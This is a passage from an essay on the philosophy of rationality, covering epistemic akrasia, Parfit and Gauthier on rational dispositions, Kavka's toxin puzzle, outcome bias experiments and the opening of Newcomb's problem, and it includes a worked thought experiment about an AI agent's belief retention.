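Lasonen-Aarnio, who rejects the defeat view of such warnings, thinks that Lobelia can still know that Penelope did it. She criticises Lobelia because the same disposition would lead Lobelia to ignore the warning even if the friend were right. Lobelia could not be disposed to ignore only misleading warnings, because she would have to be sensitive to errors that she had failed to detect. Climbers check their knots every time for a similar reason. A climber who hasn't noticed that she tied a knot badly can't use the mistake as a cue to check it.

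That leaves Lobelia with two feasible dispositions, to keep her beliefs in the face of such warnings or to give them up. Lasonen-Aarnio scores each by its results across the relevant cases, which are normal ones in which Lobelia gets a warning of this kind. Let *k* be the value of knowledge, *t* the value of a belief that is merely true, and −*f* the value of a false belief, with 0 for having no belief. If these outcomes make up shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ of the cases, then:

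Score for keeping = *w*₁*k* + *w*₂*t* − *w*₃*f*

Giving up the belief always scores zero. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief scores further below zero than knowledge scores above it, and that a merely true belief scores no higher than knowledge. Keeping such beliefs therefore scores below zero whenever at least half of them are false. If nine in ten such warnings are accurate, far more than half of the beliefs will be false, because flawed reasoning rarely happens to reach the truth. If the friend had said only that there was a 10 per cent chance of hypoxia, keeping the belief might be the better disposition, so on this theory people need not abandon a belief at every hint of error.

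Lasonen-Aarnio applies the same idea to people who do not intend to do what they believe they ought to do. She imagines a candidate lifeguard whose employer has secretly put him in a realistic simulation. He watches a swimmer go under and does nothing. Afterwards he correctly points out that nobody was drowning, but he could not have told the difference and would have done nothing at a real pool either. A false belief about what one ought to do is like the simulated swimmer, because the person who holds it cannot tell it from a true one. So Nora may do better by ignoring a mistaken conclusion than by following it, but Lasonen-Aarnio says, in a passage Agolli quotes, that such a person "is still manifesting a bad disposition".

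This lets defenders of the traditional view criticise Emily while admitting that she was right to leave chemistry. It also lets them judge the disposition separately from the act, whereas David Gauthier claims that a good disposition makes the acts it produces rational. But an act can show several dispositions at once. Emily's resignation may show both a bad tendency to disregard her own conclusions and a good sensitivity to being in the wrong job. If that sensitivity made her disregard the conclusion, and she would have followed a sounder one, it is hard to see what the separate bad tendency was.

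Whether to blame someone is a separate question. Lasonen-Aarnio says that if Lobelia had grown up in a community that taught dogmatism as a virtue, she might be blameless, but her disposition would be just as bad. Jantsch (2026), in *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, describes Lasonen-Aarnio's framework as symmetrical, since it allows people to deserve blame for right acts and praise for wrong ones. He agrees that people can deserve blame for right acts, as a doctor could if she never looked at the chart and happened to prescribe the right drug. But he thinks an act deserves praise only if the person's sensitivity to what makes it right helps explain why it succeeded, and a wrong act has no success to explain. If a careful doctor makes every check and still prescribes the wrong drug, Jantsch would let us praise her carefulness but not the prescription.

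### Testing the premise on an AI agent

Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism depends on the premise that people cannot feasibly tell misleading warnings from accurate ones. Agolli points out that this is a claim about how human minds work, and that it could be false of an artificial mind. The case for always giving way to warnings also needs a stronger premise than the one Lasonen-Aarnio states. She denies that people can have a disposition to tell the two kinds of warning apart perfectly, but an imperfect disposition might still do better than always giving way.

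Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and soundly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns, without finding any particular error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. The agent still believes the conclusion, so it is epistemically akratic. Suppose that the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and that the self-assessment can't access this signal.

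In Agolli's worked example, such an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. Of these, 900 are ill-founded, meaning they came from defective reasoning, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses one point, and giving up either kind scores nothing. The signal is present in 95 of the well-founded cases and 45 of the ill-founded ones.

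| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep only those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should abandon its conclusion every time if it has no signal, as Lasonen-Aarnio's argument implies, but with a signal it does better by keeping some conclusions. About 68 per cent of the conclusions it keeps are well-founded, compared with 10 per cent of all one thousand.

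But there are nine ill-founded conclusions for every well-founded one, so with equal points at stake, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to appear when the reasoning was sound as when it was defective. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If a signal appeared in 80 per cent of the sound cases and 10 per cent of the defective ones, the agent would keep 80 good conclusions and 90 bad ones, for a score of −10, and would do better to give them all up.

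The self-assessment is also accurate overall. Agolli gives it a separate cue, such as the result of a fallible check that the other process does not use. Out of 1,000 conclusions, it approves 60, of which 40 are well-founded, and rejects 940, of which 880 are ill-founded, so it is right about 920. But a veto would change the outcome only where the self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep. It is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases, so giving it a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

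Of the self-assessment's 920 correct verdicts, 836 are rejections of conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway, so most of its good record comes from cases in which it made no difference. Similarly, a person's considered judgments could be right nearly always but wrong in most of the cases where she feels a strong pull to ignore them. Her general record would then be a poor reason to follow her judgment in those cases.

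Agolli still sees a use for the agent's self-assessment. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps, 38 of the 39 that pass the self-assessment are well-founded, compared with only 57 of the 101 that fail it. Suppose that the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same points at stake, and can give up 0.2 points to find out whether one is well-founded. Reporting the 101 that fail without checking them would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the well-founded ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The agent does best if it keeps believing these conclusions but checks them before telling anyone. Similarly, Nora could have asked for a second opinion before letting anyone operate.

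According to Agolli, Lasonen-Aarnio thinks akratic dispositions are bad because they lead people to disregard good and bad verdicts indiscriminately. This agent's disposition is selective. Among the conclusions its self-assessment rejects, it keeps 57 of the 60 well-founded ones and only 44 of the 880 ill-founded ones. Agolli leaves open whether the agent's akratic beliefs are rational, which may depend on whether the signal counts as part of its evidence, but it is hard to see the disposition as incompetence.

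A conflict between an agent's belief and its self-assessment is not enough to show which kind of disposition the agent is acting on. Another of Agolli's agents concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. When it assesses its reasoning, the agent correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but keeps it anyway. Its belief and self-assessment conflict just as the other agent's do, but this agent is being stubborn and ought to give up the conclusion.

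The example shows only that such an agent is possible, and Agolli does not claim that any current AI system has this structure. Agolli does cite suggestive evidence from a study by Orgad and colleagues, in which a classifier that read a language model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. But the study measured whether answers were correct, and bad reasoning can still produce a correct answer. Nobody has yet shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment.

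The example also does not refute Lasonen-Aarnio's premise about people, since she says only that such dispositions are not normally feasible for humans. Agolli thinks the argument would apply to any human with the same structure, but that existing work on unconscious control of thought does not establish that such people exist. Emily is a plausible candidate if her moods generally followed how well her work suited her.

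In that case, she was akratic only because she didn't know how good a guide her unhappiness was. Agolli's self-assessment would approve every conclusion that the agent keeps if it had access to the signal, or to how often the agent had been right to stand firm. Similarly, if Emily had learned that her moods had a good record, she would have had grounds to reason upstream, as Hinchman puts it, and drop the judgment that she should stay. But Nora has never had to choose a treatment for her knee before, so she has no record from which to judge whether her urge to book the surgery was a response to anything but the wait.

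## Good dispositions that lead to bad acts

In one version of her story, Nora trained herself to accept the first appointment a clinic offers, because she had lost months to dithering. Then a receptionist offered her an operation she could see was the worse option, and she accepted it out of habit.

Her analysis was sound, and she has the habit because of it. The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier argued for more than a decade about acts like this one. Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition worth having. Parfit held that a person can rationally make herself into someone who will act irrationally.

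### The robber and the drug

Parfit's best-known example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. But the man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats are now pointless and that the man is in no state to call the police. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the drugged man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit says that it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he did afterwards was irrational.

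Gauthier replied that the mad acts convince the robber, so they benefit the man and everyone should agree that they are rational. Parfit answered by changing the case. The robber has watched the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so he needs no further convincing. Burning the manuscripts is now only a side effect of being in a state that benefits the man. Faking the madness would be better still, but we can suppose that the drug produces a look in the eyes that nobody can fake.

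The man may even burn his manuscripts because he believes that doing so is irrational. But someone so heavily drugged probably does not act freely, so he is not a clear case of akrasia. Nora is a clearer one, since she could have put the phone down.

### Gauthier's argument from promises

Gauthier designed his view for promises, and it sounds odd when applied to a man burning his own manuscripts. He assumed that a rational person maximizes her own expected utility, meaning the value to her of each possible result, weighted by its probability. He wanted to show that such a person would keep her agreements even when she knew she would lose something by it.

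Suppose that in May, Paul spends a day mending his neighbour Ines's roof in return for her promise to spend a day on his in June. Each day of help saves the other person three days of working alone, so if both do their share, each gains two days overall. But by June Ines has her roof, nobody else knows about the deal, and she and Paul are unlikely to need each other again. If she breaks her promise, she gains three days instead of two.

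Gauthier's answer begins in May. He calls people "translucent", meaning that others can sometimes see what they really intend. If Paul sees that Ines will break her promise, he won't help her, and she gains nothing. If people see through promise-breakers with probability *q* and always recognise the trustworthy, a promise-breaker can expect to gain 3(1 − *q*) days from each deal, and a trustworthy person gains 2. The trustworthy person does better if *q* is more than a third.

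Whether trustworthiness pays is an empirical matter, as Darwall (1986) points out in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, and a gifted liar might do better by pretending to be trustworthy. Gauthier later gave up the claim that people could not deceive each other. But even if trustworthiness pays, it does not follow that Ines is rational to climb onto Paul's roof in June. On the standard self-interest theory, the rational act is the one that can be expected to go best for the agent, and staying at home would go better for Ines. Gauthier applied that test only to dispositions, and counted an act as rational if it came from a disposition that passed.

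### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

A disposition can pay at one time and not at another, so Gauthier had to say when it must pay. Parfit distinguishes three answers:

- **(A)** If someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably believed that this would make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
- **(B)** If someone has reason to believe that acquiring a disposition did make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
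- **(C)** If someone has reason to believe that having a disposition is making her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.

Gauthier started with (A). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tested it on threats instead of promises. Two castaways on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and has become disposed to carry out his threats whatever the cost to himself, and he plans to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, whatever the cost, and he does. Unluckily, the man with the bomb then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut.

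According to (A), the castaway is rational to refuse the coconut to the man threatening him, even though he knows that refusing will kill them both. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved," but later retreated to (B). That view does not imply that the castaway should refuse, because once he faces the fatal threat, he no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better.

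Parfit then revised the case. Suppose that the disposition saved the castaway's life earlier, perhaps by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it did make his life go better, even if it kills him today, so (B) again implies that he should refuse. Parfit admits that it makes some sense to stay true to a promise-keeping disposition after benefiting from it, but he sees no sense in staying true to a habit of ignoring threats.

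Parfit also adds a rescue party to the example, in case anyone thinks that death is no worse than slavery. If the castaway hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. So it would now be rational for him to get rid of his disposition if he could. Gauthier would have to agree, because people do better if they drop dispositions that have become disastrous. But if it would be irrational to keep a disposition, it is hard to see how having it could make it rational to die.

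That leaves (C), which handles the castaway correctly but no longer supports Gauthier's argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps Ines in May, while Paul is deciding whether to mend her roof. Unless she is negotiating another deal in June, it doesn't help her then, and she would gain by losing the disposition just long enough to break her word.

| Does the principle imply that the act is rational? | (A) | (B) | (C) |
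|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the coconut, in the original case | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing it when the disposition once saved his life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping a promise that one could safely break | Yes | Yes | No |
| Burning the manuscripts while the robber is still there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gauthier needs a column with a "yes" for the promise and a "no" for everything else, but there isn't one. He might try changing the castaway's disposition to exclude threats that would be disastrous to ignore, but he thought that any such exception could have made the disposition less useful beforehand, presumably because the man with the bomb could see and exploit it. Parfit adds that if threat-ignorers may have exceptions, so may promise-keepers.

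Gauthier might also say that a truly trustworthy person cannot break her word, so it makes no sense to say that she ought to. Parfit replies that the castaway may be just as unable to hand over the coconut. The strength of his disposition might spare him some kinds of criticism, but it does not make blowing himself up rational.

A commenter on Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online retelling of the story, objected that the castaway need not be irrational, as long as the other man believes he is. Parfit agrees that appearing to have the disposition would be better than having it. He rules out faking for Gauthier's sake, because if people could fake their dispositions, Ines could fake trustworthiness.

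### Whether a useful theory is therefore true

Gauthier also argued, more generally, that people who accept his theory do better for themselves than people who accept the standard self-interest theory. The standard theory therefore implies that people who accept it should switch to his. He concluded that his theory was the correct one.

One can doubt the claim about who does better. Someone who accepts the standard theory also has good reason to acquire useful dispositions, since acquiring them is best for her. Nora would have trained herself into the same habit on either theory. The two theories differ only on what she should do when the receptionist makes the offer.

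Gauthier could answer that people find it hard to become disposed to do what they think irrational. He argued this about nuclear deterrence. A government might protect its country by intending to retaliate against an attack, but it could not form that intention if it thought retaliating would be irrational. Parfit says this can't be true of every disposition, since the man with the robber only had to swallow something to acquire his. He finds the claim fairly plausible for promises, so he allows that believing Gauthier's theory might be useful.

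The philosopher Shelly Kagan explained in a letter to Parfit why this would not be enough. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what people should believe do not matter. Either way, the argument does not support Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the standard theory and argued directly that accepting his own theory would be better for us. But he also admitted that a demon could reward people for false beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, a belief that would be useful but still false. Parfit concludes that Gauthier has shown, at most, that it would be useful to believe it rational to keep promises even when keeping them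 is worse for us.

Kagan's objection defeats any argument from the usefulness of believing a theory, but Gauthier did not rely only on such arguments. The philosopher David Lewis had said it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. A patient can be right to take a medicine and still regret the nausea. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient can't decide to skip the nausea, whereas Nora can put the phone down. But this difference seems to help Parfit, since she could then have the benefits of her habit without the operation.

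### Starting from an aim or from a person

Darwall, writing soon after *Reasons and Persons* appeared, thought these examples would never settle the matter, because Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about how to build a theory of rationality.

In defending the self-interest theory, Parfit starts with the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. He assesses acts and dispositions separately against this aim, so he has no reason to expect the two verdicts to match. Darwall compares this with a utilitarian defense. Someone who was always calculating how to do the most good might make a poor friend, and so do less good than a person who loved her friends. Utilitarians reply that their principle is about which acts are right, not about which motives people should have.

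Gauthier asks which dispositions a fully rational person would have, and counts an act as rational if she would choose it. He relies on what Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle, which says that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices she makes from them. Gauthier uses it to argue that since a fully rational person would be disposed to keep her agreements, keeping them is rational. Parfit rejects the principle and offers the threat-ignorer as a counterexample.

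The principle requires only that the two verdicts match. It leaves open which one determines the other, and Parfit can in a sense accept it. He can say that the supremely rational motive is the desire that one's life go as well as possible, and acts that succeed in serving that desire are rational by his standard. But he would then be deriving what a rational person is like from the aim, and Gauthier needs to argue in the opposite direction.

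Darwall's reading gives Gauthier a better reply to Kagan. If Gauthier starts with the rational person, he doesn't have to say that the standard theory recommends his own. He can say that a disposition to keep agreements is part of being fully rational, and that asking which disposition one would choose is only a way to find this out. Darwall also thought that Gauthier could agree with Parfit about the robbery, because the drugged man is not following any principle of choice that could make his acts rational. But according to Parfit, Gauthier later said that the drug-induced acts were rational.

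The words "fully rational" matter in Nora's case. Gauthier allowed that people with faulty reasoning may need special principles to correct for it. A wishful thinker, for example, should distrust her own hopeful predictions. But he denied that an act is rational just because it fits such a correction. Nora's habit is also a correction, since a fully rational person would not dither for months and so would not need it. Her accepting the operation therefore counts as rational under (A) and (B), but not under the Inheritance Principle.

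Darwall's own criticism is that Gauthier's theory "threatens to come apart". For Gauthier, a disposition is rational if it maximizes the person's utility, so his account of the rational person also starts from an aim. But if serving that aim makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why it should not also make an act rational. Gauthier could define a rational act as one that a rational person is disposed to perform, but Ines could accept that definition and still ask whether she ought to mend Paul's roof. The natural answer is no if only her own utility matters in the end.

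This seems to mean that Gauthier has to give something up. Darwall suggests keeping the idea that rational acts are the ones a rational person would choose, and dropping the idea that a rational person is whoever gets the most utility. In his sketch, which he models on Kant and John Rawls, principles of rational conduct are those that people would choose for everyone if they had to be impartial between all rational persons. This removes the tension, but Gauthier had hoped to show that even a purely self-interested person has reason to keep her promises. The people in Darwall's sketch are not purely self-interested, since they have to be impartial from the start.

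Williamson, in his disposition-oriented standard, also judges beliefs by what a rational person would believe. But his rational person is disposed to follow her evidence whether or not doing so benefits her, so he can use the standard without accepting Gauthier's view.

### Whether the act still goes against the analysis

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) finds two accounts in Gauthier's writings of what a disposition is. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes Ines keep her promise whatever she would prefer to do in June. Or it could be a new preference. Ines would then have come to care about keeping agreements with people who also care about keeping them, and this would matter more to her than a free day.

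MacIntosh thinks that either answer is a problem for Gauthier. If a mechanism makes Ines mend the roof, she does not seem to do it freely or rationally. She has only arranged, for good reasons, to behave irrationally later. If she now prefers to keep her word, she acts both freely and rationally, but she is no longer holding back from maximizing her own utility, because she is getting what she most wants.

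The same choice makes it hard to find a clear case of rational akrasia. An irresistible mechanism would make the act unfree, and a new preference would probably change Ines's view of what is best, so she would no longer be acting against it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an extreme version of the mechanism called "binding", in which a person effectively turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Schwarz says this future self does not decide to do anything when the time comes.

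Nora's habit falls in between. It is strong enough to move her, but she can resist it, and it has not changed her mind about the operation. So she is akratic, and MacIntosh has an objection to calling her act rational. Whatever justified acquiring a disposition would also justify dropping it once it has served its purpose. A promise-keeping disposition may need to be permanent for anyone to trust it. That is a good reason to want a permanent one in May, but it does not make acting on the disposition in June rational.

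### A million dollars for an intention

Gauthier's opponents say that Ines should break her promise once she has her roof. In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which changing your mind lets nobody down. A trustworthy billionaire shows you a toxin that will cause you a day of pain but no other harm. He will give you a million dollars if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention tonight, and he will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

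This looks like an easy way to become rich. Kavka argued that you would probably go home with nothing. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won the money or failed to win it, whatever you do then.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
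3. You can see this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
5. So you cannot form the intention, and you cannot win the money.

Gauthier accepts the fourth step and rejects the second. The results of drinking will give you no reason to drink, but he thinks it will still be rational to carry out your intention, because forming it was rational and everything has turned out as you expected. Forming it was rational because it was worth a million dollars. If you can see tonight that drinking will be rational, you can intend to do it and get the money.

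Levy first considers whether the intention might bind you like a promise to yourself. He thinks it doesn't, because you made this promise only to get richer. It therefore gives you at most a practical reason to serve your own interests, and tomorrow afternoon you will serve them better by pouring the toxin away.

Gauthier's main argument compares whole courses of action:

| Course of action | Money | Pain |
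|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1 million | One day |
| Never intend to drink, and don't | Nothing | None |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1 million | None |

The last row is the best, but Gauthier says that nobody can choose it as a plan. If you are planning tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. That leaves the first two rows, and the first is far better. Drinking is part of that better course, so he thinks it is rational. On his view, you should reconsider only if carrying out the plan would leave you worse off than never having made it. This is close to (B) and attractive for the same reason, since you have done very well by being the sort of person who drinks.

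Levy accepts that the first course is better than the second, but denies that this settles whether to drink. Gauthier judges courses of action by comparing their results. By the same reasoning, he should compare the results of drinking with those of not drinking, and drinking has the worse results. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier for treating acts and courses of action differently. Gauthier says that people do better in the long run if they stick to their plans, but that could be true even if some of those plans include irrational acts.

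This puts the burden of proof on Gauthier but doesn't refute him. People sometimes judge a rule by its results and an act by the rule. Most of us think a driver should stop at a red light because it is the law, and that the law is good because it prevents crashes. But if the road is empty for miles and no police are watching, a driver who cares only about arriving early has no reason of his own to wait. The person with the toxin is in a similar position, since she has the money and nobody cares whether she drinks it.

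If Levy is right, drinking would be irrational, but you might still be able to win the money. Michael Bratman distinguishes having a reason to intend something from having a reason to cause yourself to intend it, and thinks the million dollars gives you only the second kind. You might, for instance, pay a hypnotist to give you the intention, if the billionaire's rules allowed it. *Resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009), a blog post about the puzzle, suggests using what George Ainslie called a private side bet. The billionaire forbids bets with other people, but you might make one with yourself, staking, for example, your confidence that you can keep your resolutions. If that confidence is worth more to you than a day without pain, you will have a forward-looking reason to drink tomorrow. Drinking would then be consistent with your analysis, and even Parfit could approve of it.

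### Fisher's defence, and its price

The philosopher Justin Fisher tried to rescue Gauthier's idea in his paper *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He says Gauthier's formulation had important problems and offers one he thinks is easier to defend. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists talks on the theory from 2002 to 2005, but no published version.

He assesses dispositions at what he calls the critical point, the last natural opportunity to shape them in the normal way before the choice. Roughly, he holds that a choice is rational if it comes from the disposition that it would have been best to have at that point. His theory is clearer than Gauthier's about when a disposition must be beneficial. It also allows for the fact that people cannot change their characters between hearing a threat and answering it.

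Fisher compares his theory with causal decision theory, the most widely accepted account, which recommends the act that can itself be expected to have the best consequences. He thinks that intuitions about cases, the main evidence in the argument between Parfit and Gauthier, give no strong reason to prefer either theory. He proposes to ask instead which theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. If one of those purposes is to teach people how to behave next time, his proposal has some merit, since calling Ines irrational for keeping her promise would teach children a bad lesson.

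But the approach has trouble with the island case, where the critical point presumably comes before the man with the bomb makes his fatal threat. If ignoring threats was the best disposition to have then, the theory seems to imply that the castaway is rational to refuse the coconut, even with the rescuers already on the beach. Fisher can say that intuitions about such cases carry little weight. That reply will do little to reassure anyone who is more certain that the castaway should hand over the coconut than of any theory about what the word "rational" is for.

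Schwarz groups Fisher's theory with the more recent functional decision theory, and raises a similar objection to the latter in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theorists say you should refuse, because people disposed to refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already facing it, so avoiding it is no longer one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

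Defenders can at least avoid the problem of Parfit's demon. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes rewards for how people reach a decision from rewards for the decision someone predicts they will make. A theory that ignored the first kind would not have to recommend believing whatever a demon rewards people for believing. But the castaway's disposition protects him because of what he would do, not because of how he reasons, so the distinction does not help defenders with the coconut case.

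Schwarz prefers to change what people care about. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will tend to leave him alone. If one tries anyway, the proud person will most want to refuse, and causal decision theory recommends refusing. Similarly, if Nora came to care more about having things settled than about getting each decision right, she might take the first appointment and think it the best option, all things considered. She would have the benefits of her habit without acting against her analysis, though this might not make her knee any better.

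## Judging the reasoning or judging the result

Nora might follow her analysis, do her exercises faithfully for six months and end up with a worse knee. Decision analysts would not conclude from this that she chose badly. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who regarded every real decision as a bet. Whether a bet is good depends on its stakes and odds, which stay the same even if the bet is lost.

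Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, similarly distinguishes what we have most reason to do from what it is most rational for us to do. He thinks that facts give us reasons, while our rationality depends on our beliefs. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. If the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but he can't act on it because he hasn't noticed the ice. The two coincide for anyone who knows the relevant facts.

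Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Nora's case. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know this, you have most reason to take it, yet it would be irrational to do so. Suppose only surgery will mend Nora's knee, because the scan missed some damage. When she books it against her analysis, she does what she has most reason to do. But she believes physiotherapy would be better for her, so on Parfit's view the booking is still irrational, even if the operation succeeds.

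In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist Herbert Simon separates two standards that economists and psychologists had been calling "rationality". He calls behaviour substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. This use of "substantive rationality" differs from the earlier one, which means responding correctly to the evidence one has. In Simon's sense, the only thing about the person that matters is her goals. If she wants the cheapest diet with enough protein and vitamins, the prices and nutritional content of the available foods determine what she should buy, whether or not she can work it out.

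Often nobody can find the best option by checking every one. A travelling salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 30 towns has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 140 trillion years. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient ways of finding good answers. He notes that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before they move, and that they stop searching when they find a move that is good enough. Stopping there can be procedurally rational even when a better move was available.

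Betsch and Held, a psychologist and a philosopher, also want to assess how people decide rather than how well their choices perform. They distinguish two modes of thinking. In one, a person controls the strategy they are using, and in the other, they ask whether they have understood the situation and whether a different strategy would suit it better. They propose that a decision is rational when the person can switch between these modes and balance them. Nora could have paused with the phone in her hand and asked whether weighing points from a leaflet was a good way to decide about her knee. That would have been close to what Hinchman calls reasoning upstream.

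### A good bet that loses

In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a 25-year-old man can collect a prize for visiting some holiday cottages. He can take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Suppose he wants to win as much as possible on average. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he takes it, but he wins nothing.

| Standard | Was he right to take the gamble? |
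|---|---|
| The result | No, because he could have had $200 |
| Parfit on reasons | No, if the relevant facts include where the wheel was going to stop |
| Parfit on rationality | Yes, because he believed, correctly, that the gamble was worth more on average |
| Simon's substantive rationality | Yes, given his goal, if the conditions include only the odds |
| Simon's procedural rationality | Yes if he worked out the averages, but no if he just likes the number 300 |

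The odds are favourable only because of his goal. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before may reasonably prefer the $200. If we measure the value of a sum by its square root, for example, $200 is worth about 14.1, and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 17.3, or about 13.9. A man who knew this about himself and judged the $200 better, but gambled anyway, would be acting against his analysis even if he won the $300.

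Baron and Hershey accept that results can be evidence. When a space shuttle crashes, outsiders can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, because they don't know what the people in charge knew. We can also learn about the odds from results. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many are red. But we already know everything that the man with the roulette wheel knew, and we learn nothing about a fair wheel from one spin.

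A long series of results is different from a single result, because luck tends to even out. If one man took the gamble 100 times and another took the $200 each time, the chance that the gambler would finish with less money is under one in a thousand. So if someone's way of deciding keeps leaving him poorer, it is natural to suspect that he is deciding badly.

### How people judge decisions

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, for "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05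 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the result was good. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

Forty students rated decisions about the roulette gamble on a scale from −30 to 30. On average, they rated the decision to take the gamble 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. They even rated the decision to take the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

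In another experiment, 111 students in a class each imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for the two of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mixture of red and black. In some versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. Yet when the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let this person choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less.

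Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large. The original effects for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are hard to compare with the new ones because each student in 1988 rated both versions.

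Unlike the students in 1988, most people in the new study thought they should take the result into account. Only 44 said they should not. Those 44 also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), an effect of 0.64.

These experiments show how people judge decisions. Calling the pattern a bias also requires holding that results are irrelevant to the quality of a decision, which no survey can establish. Baron and Hershey argue for this on the grounds that information available only afterwards cannot help anyone decide. If their argument is correct, it is correct even if most participants disagree. The 44 do seem to have violated their own standard, but probably without noticing, in which case they were not akratic.

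The findings are also a reason to be careful with philosophers' examples, which tell readers how things turned out. Arpaly tells readers that Emily was settled in another job a few years after she quit chemistry. If Emily had been out of work for ten years instead, her reasons on the day she quit would have been the same, but readers might find her less rational.

### Newcomb's problem

The man who lost at roulette can blame bad luck. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts how Robert Nozick's 1969 essay introduced philosophers to a problem in which one kind of reasoner can expect to do badly almost every time.

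You see two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. You know that someone who predicts such choices with 99 per cent accuracy predicted yours yesterday. You also know that he put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both.

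| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
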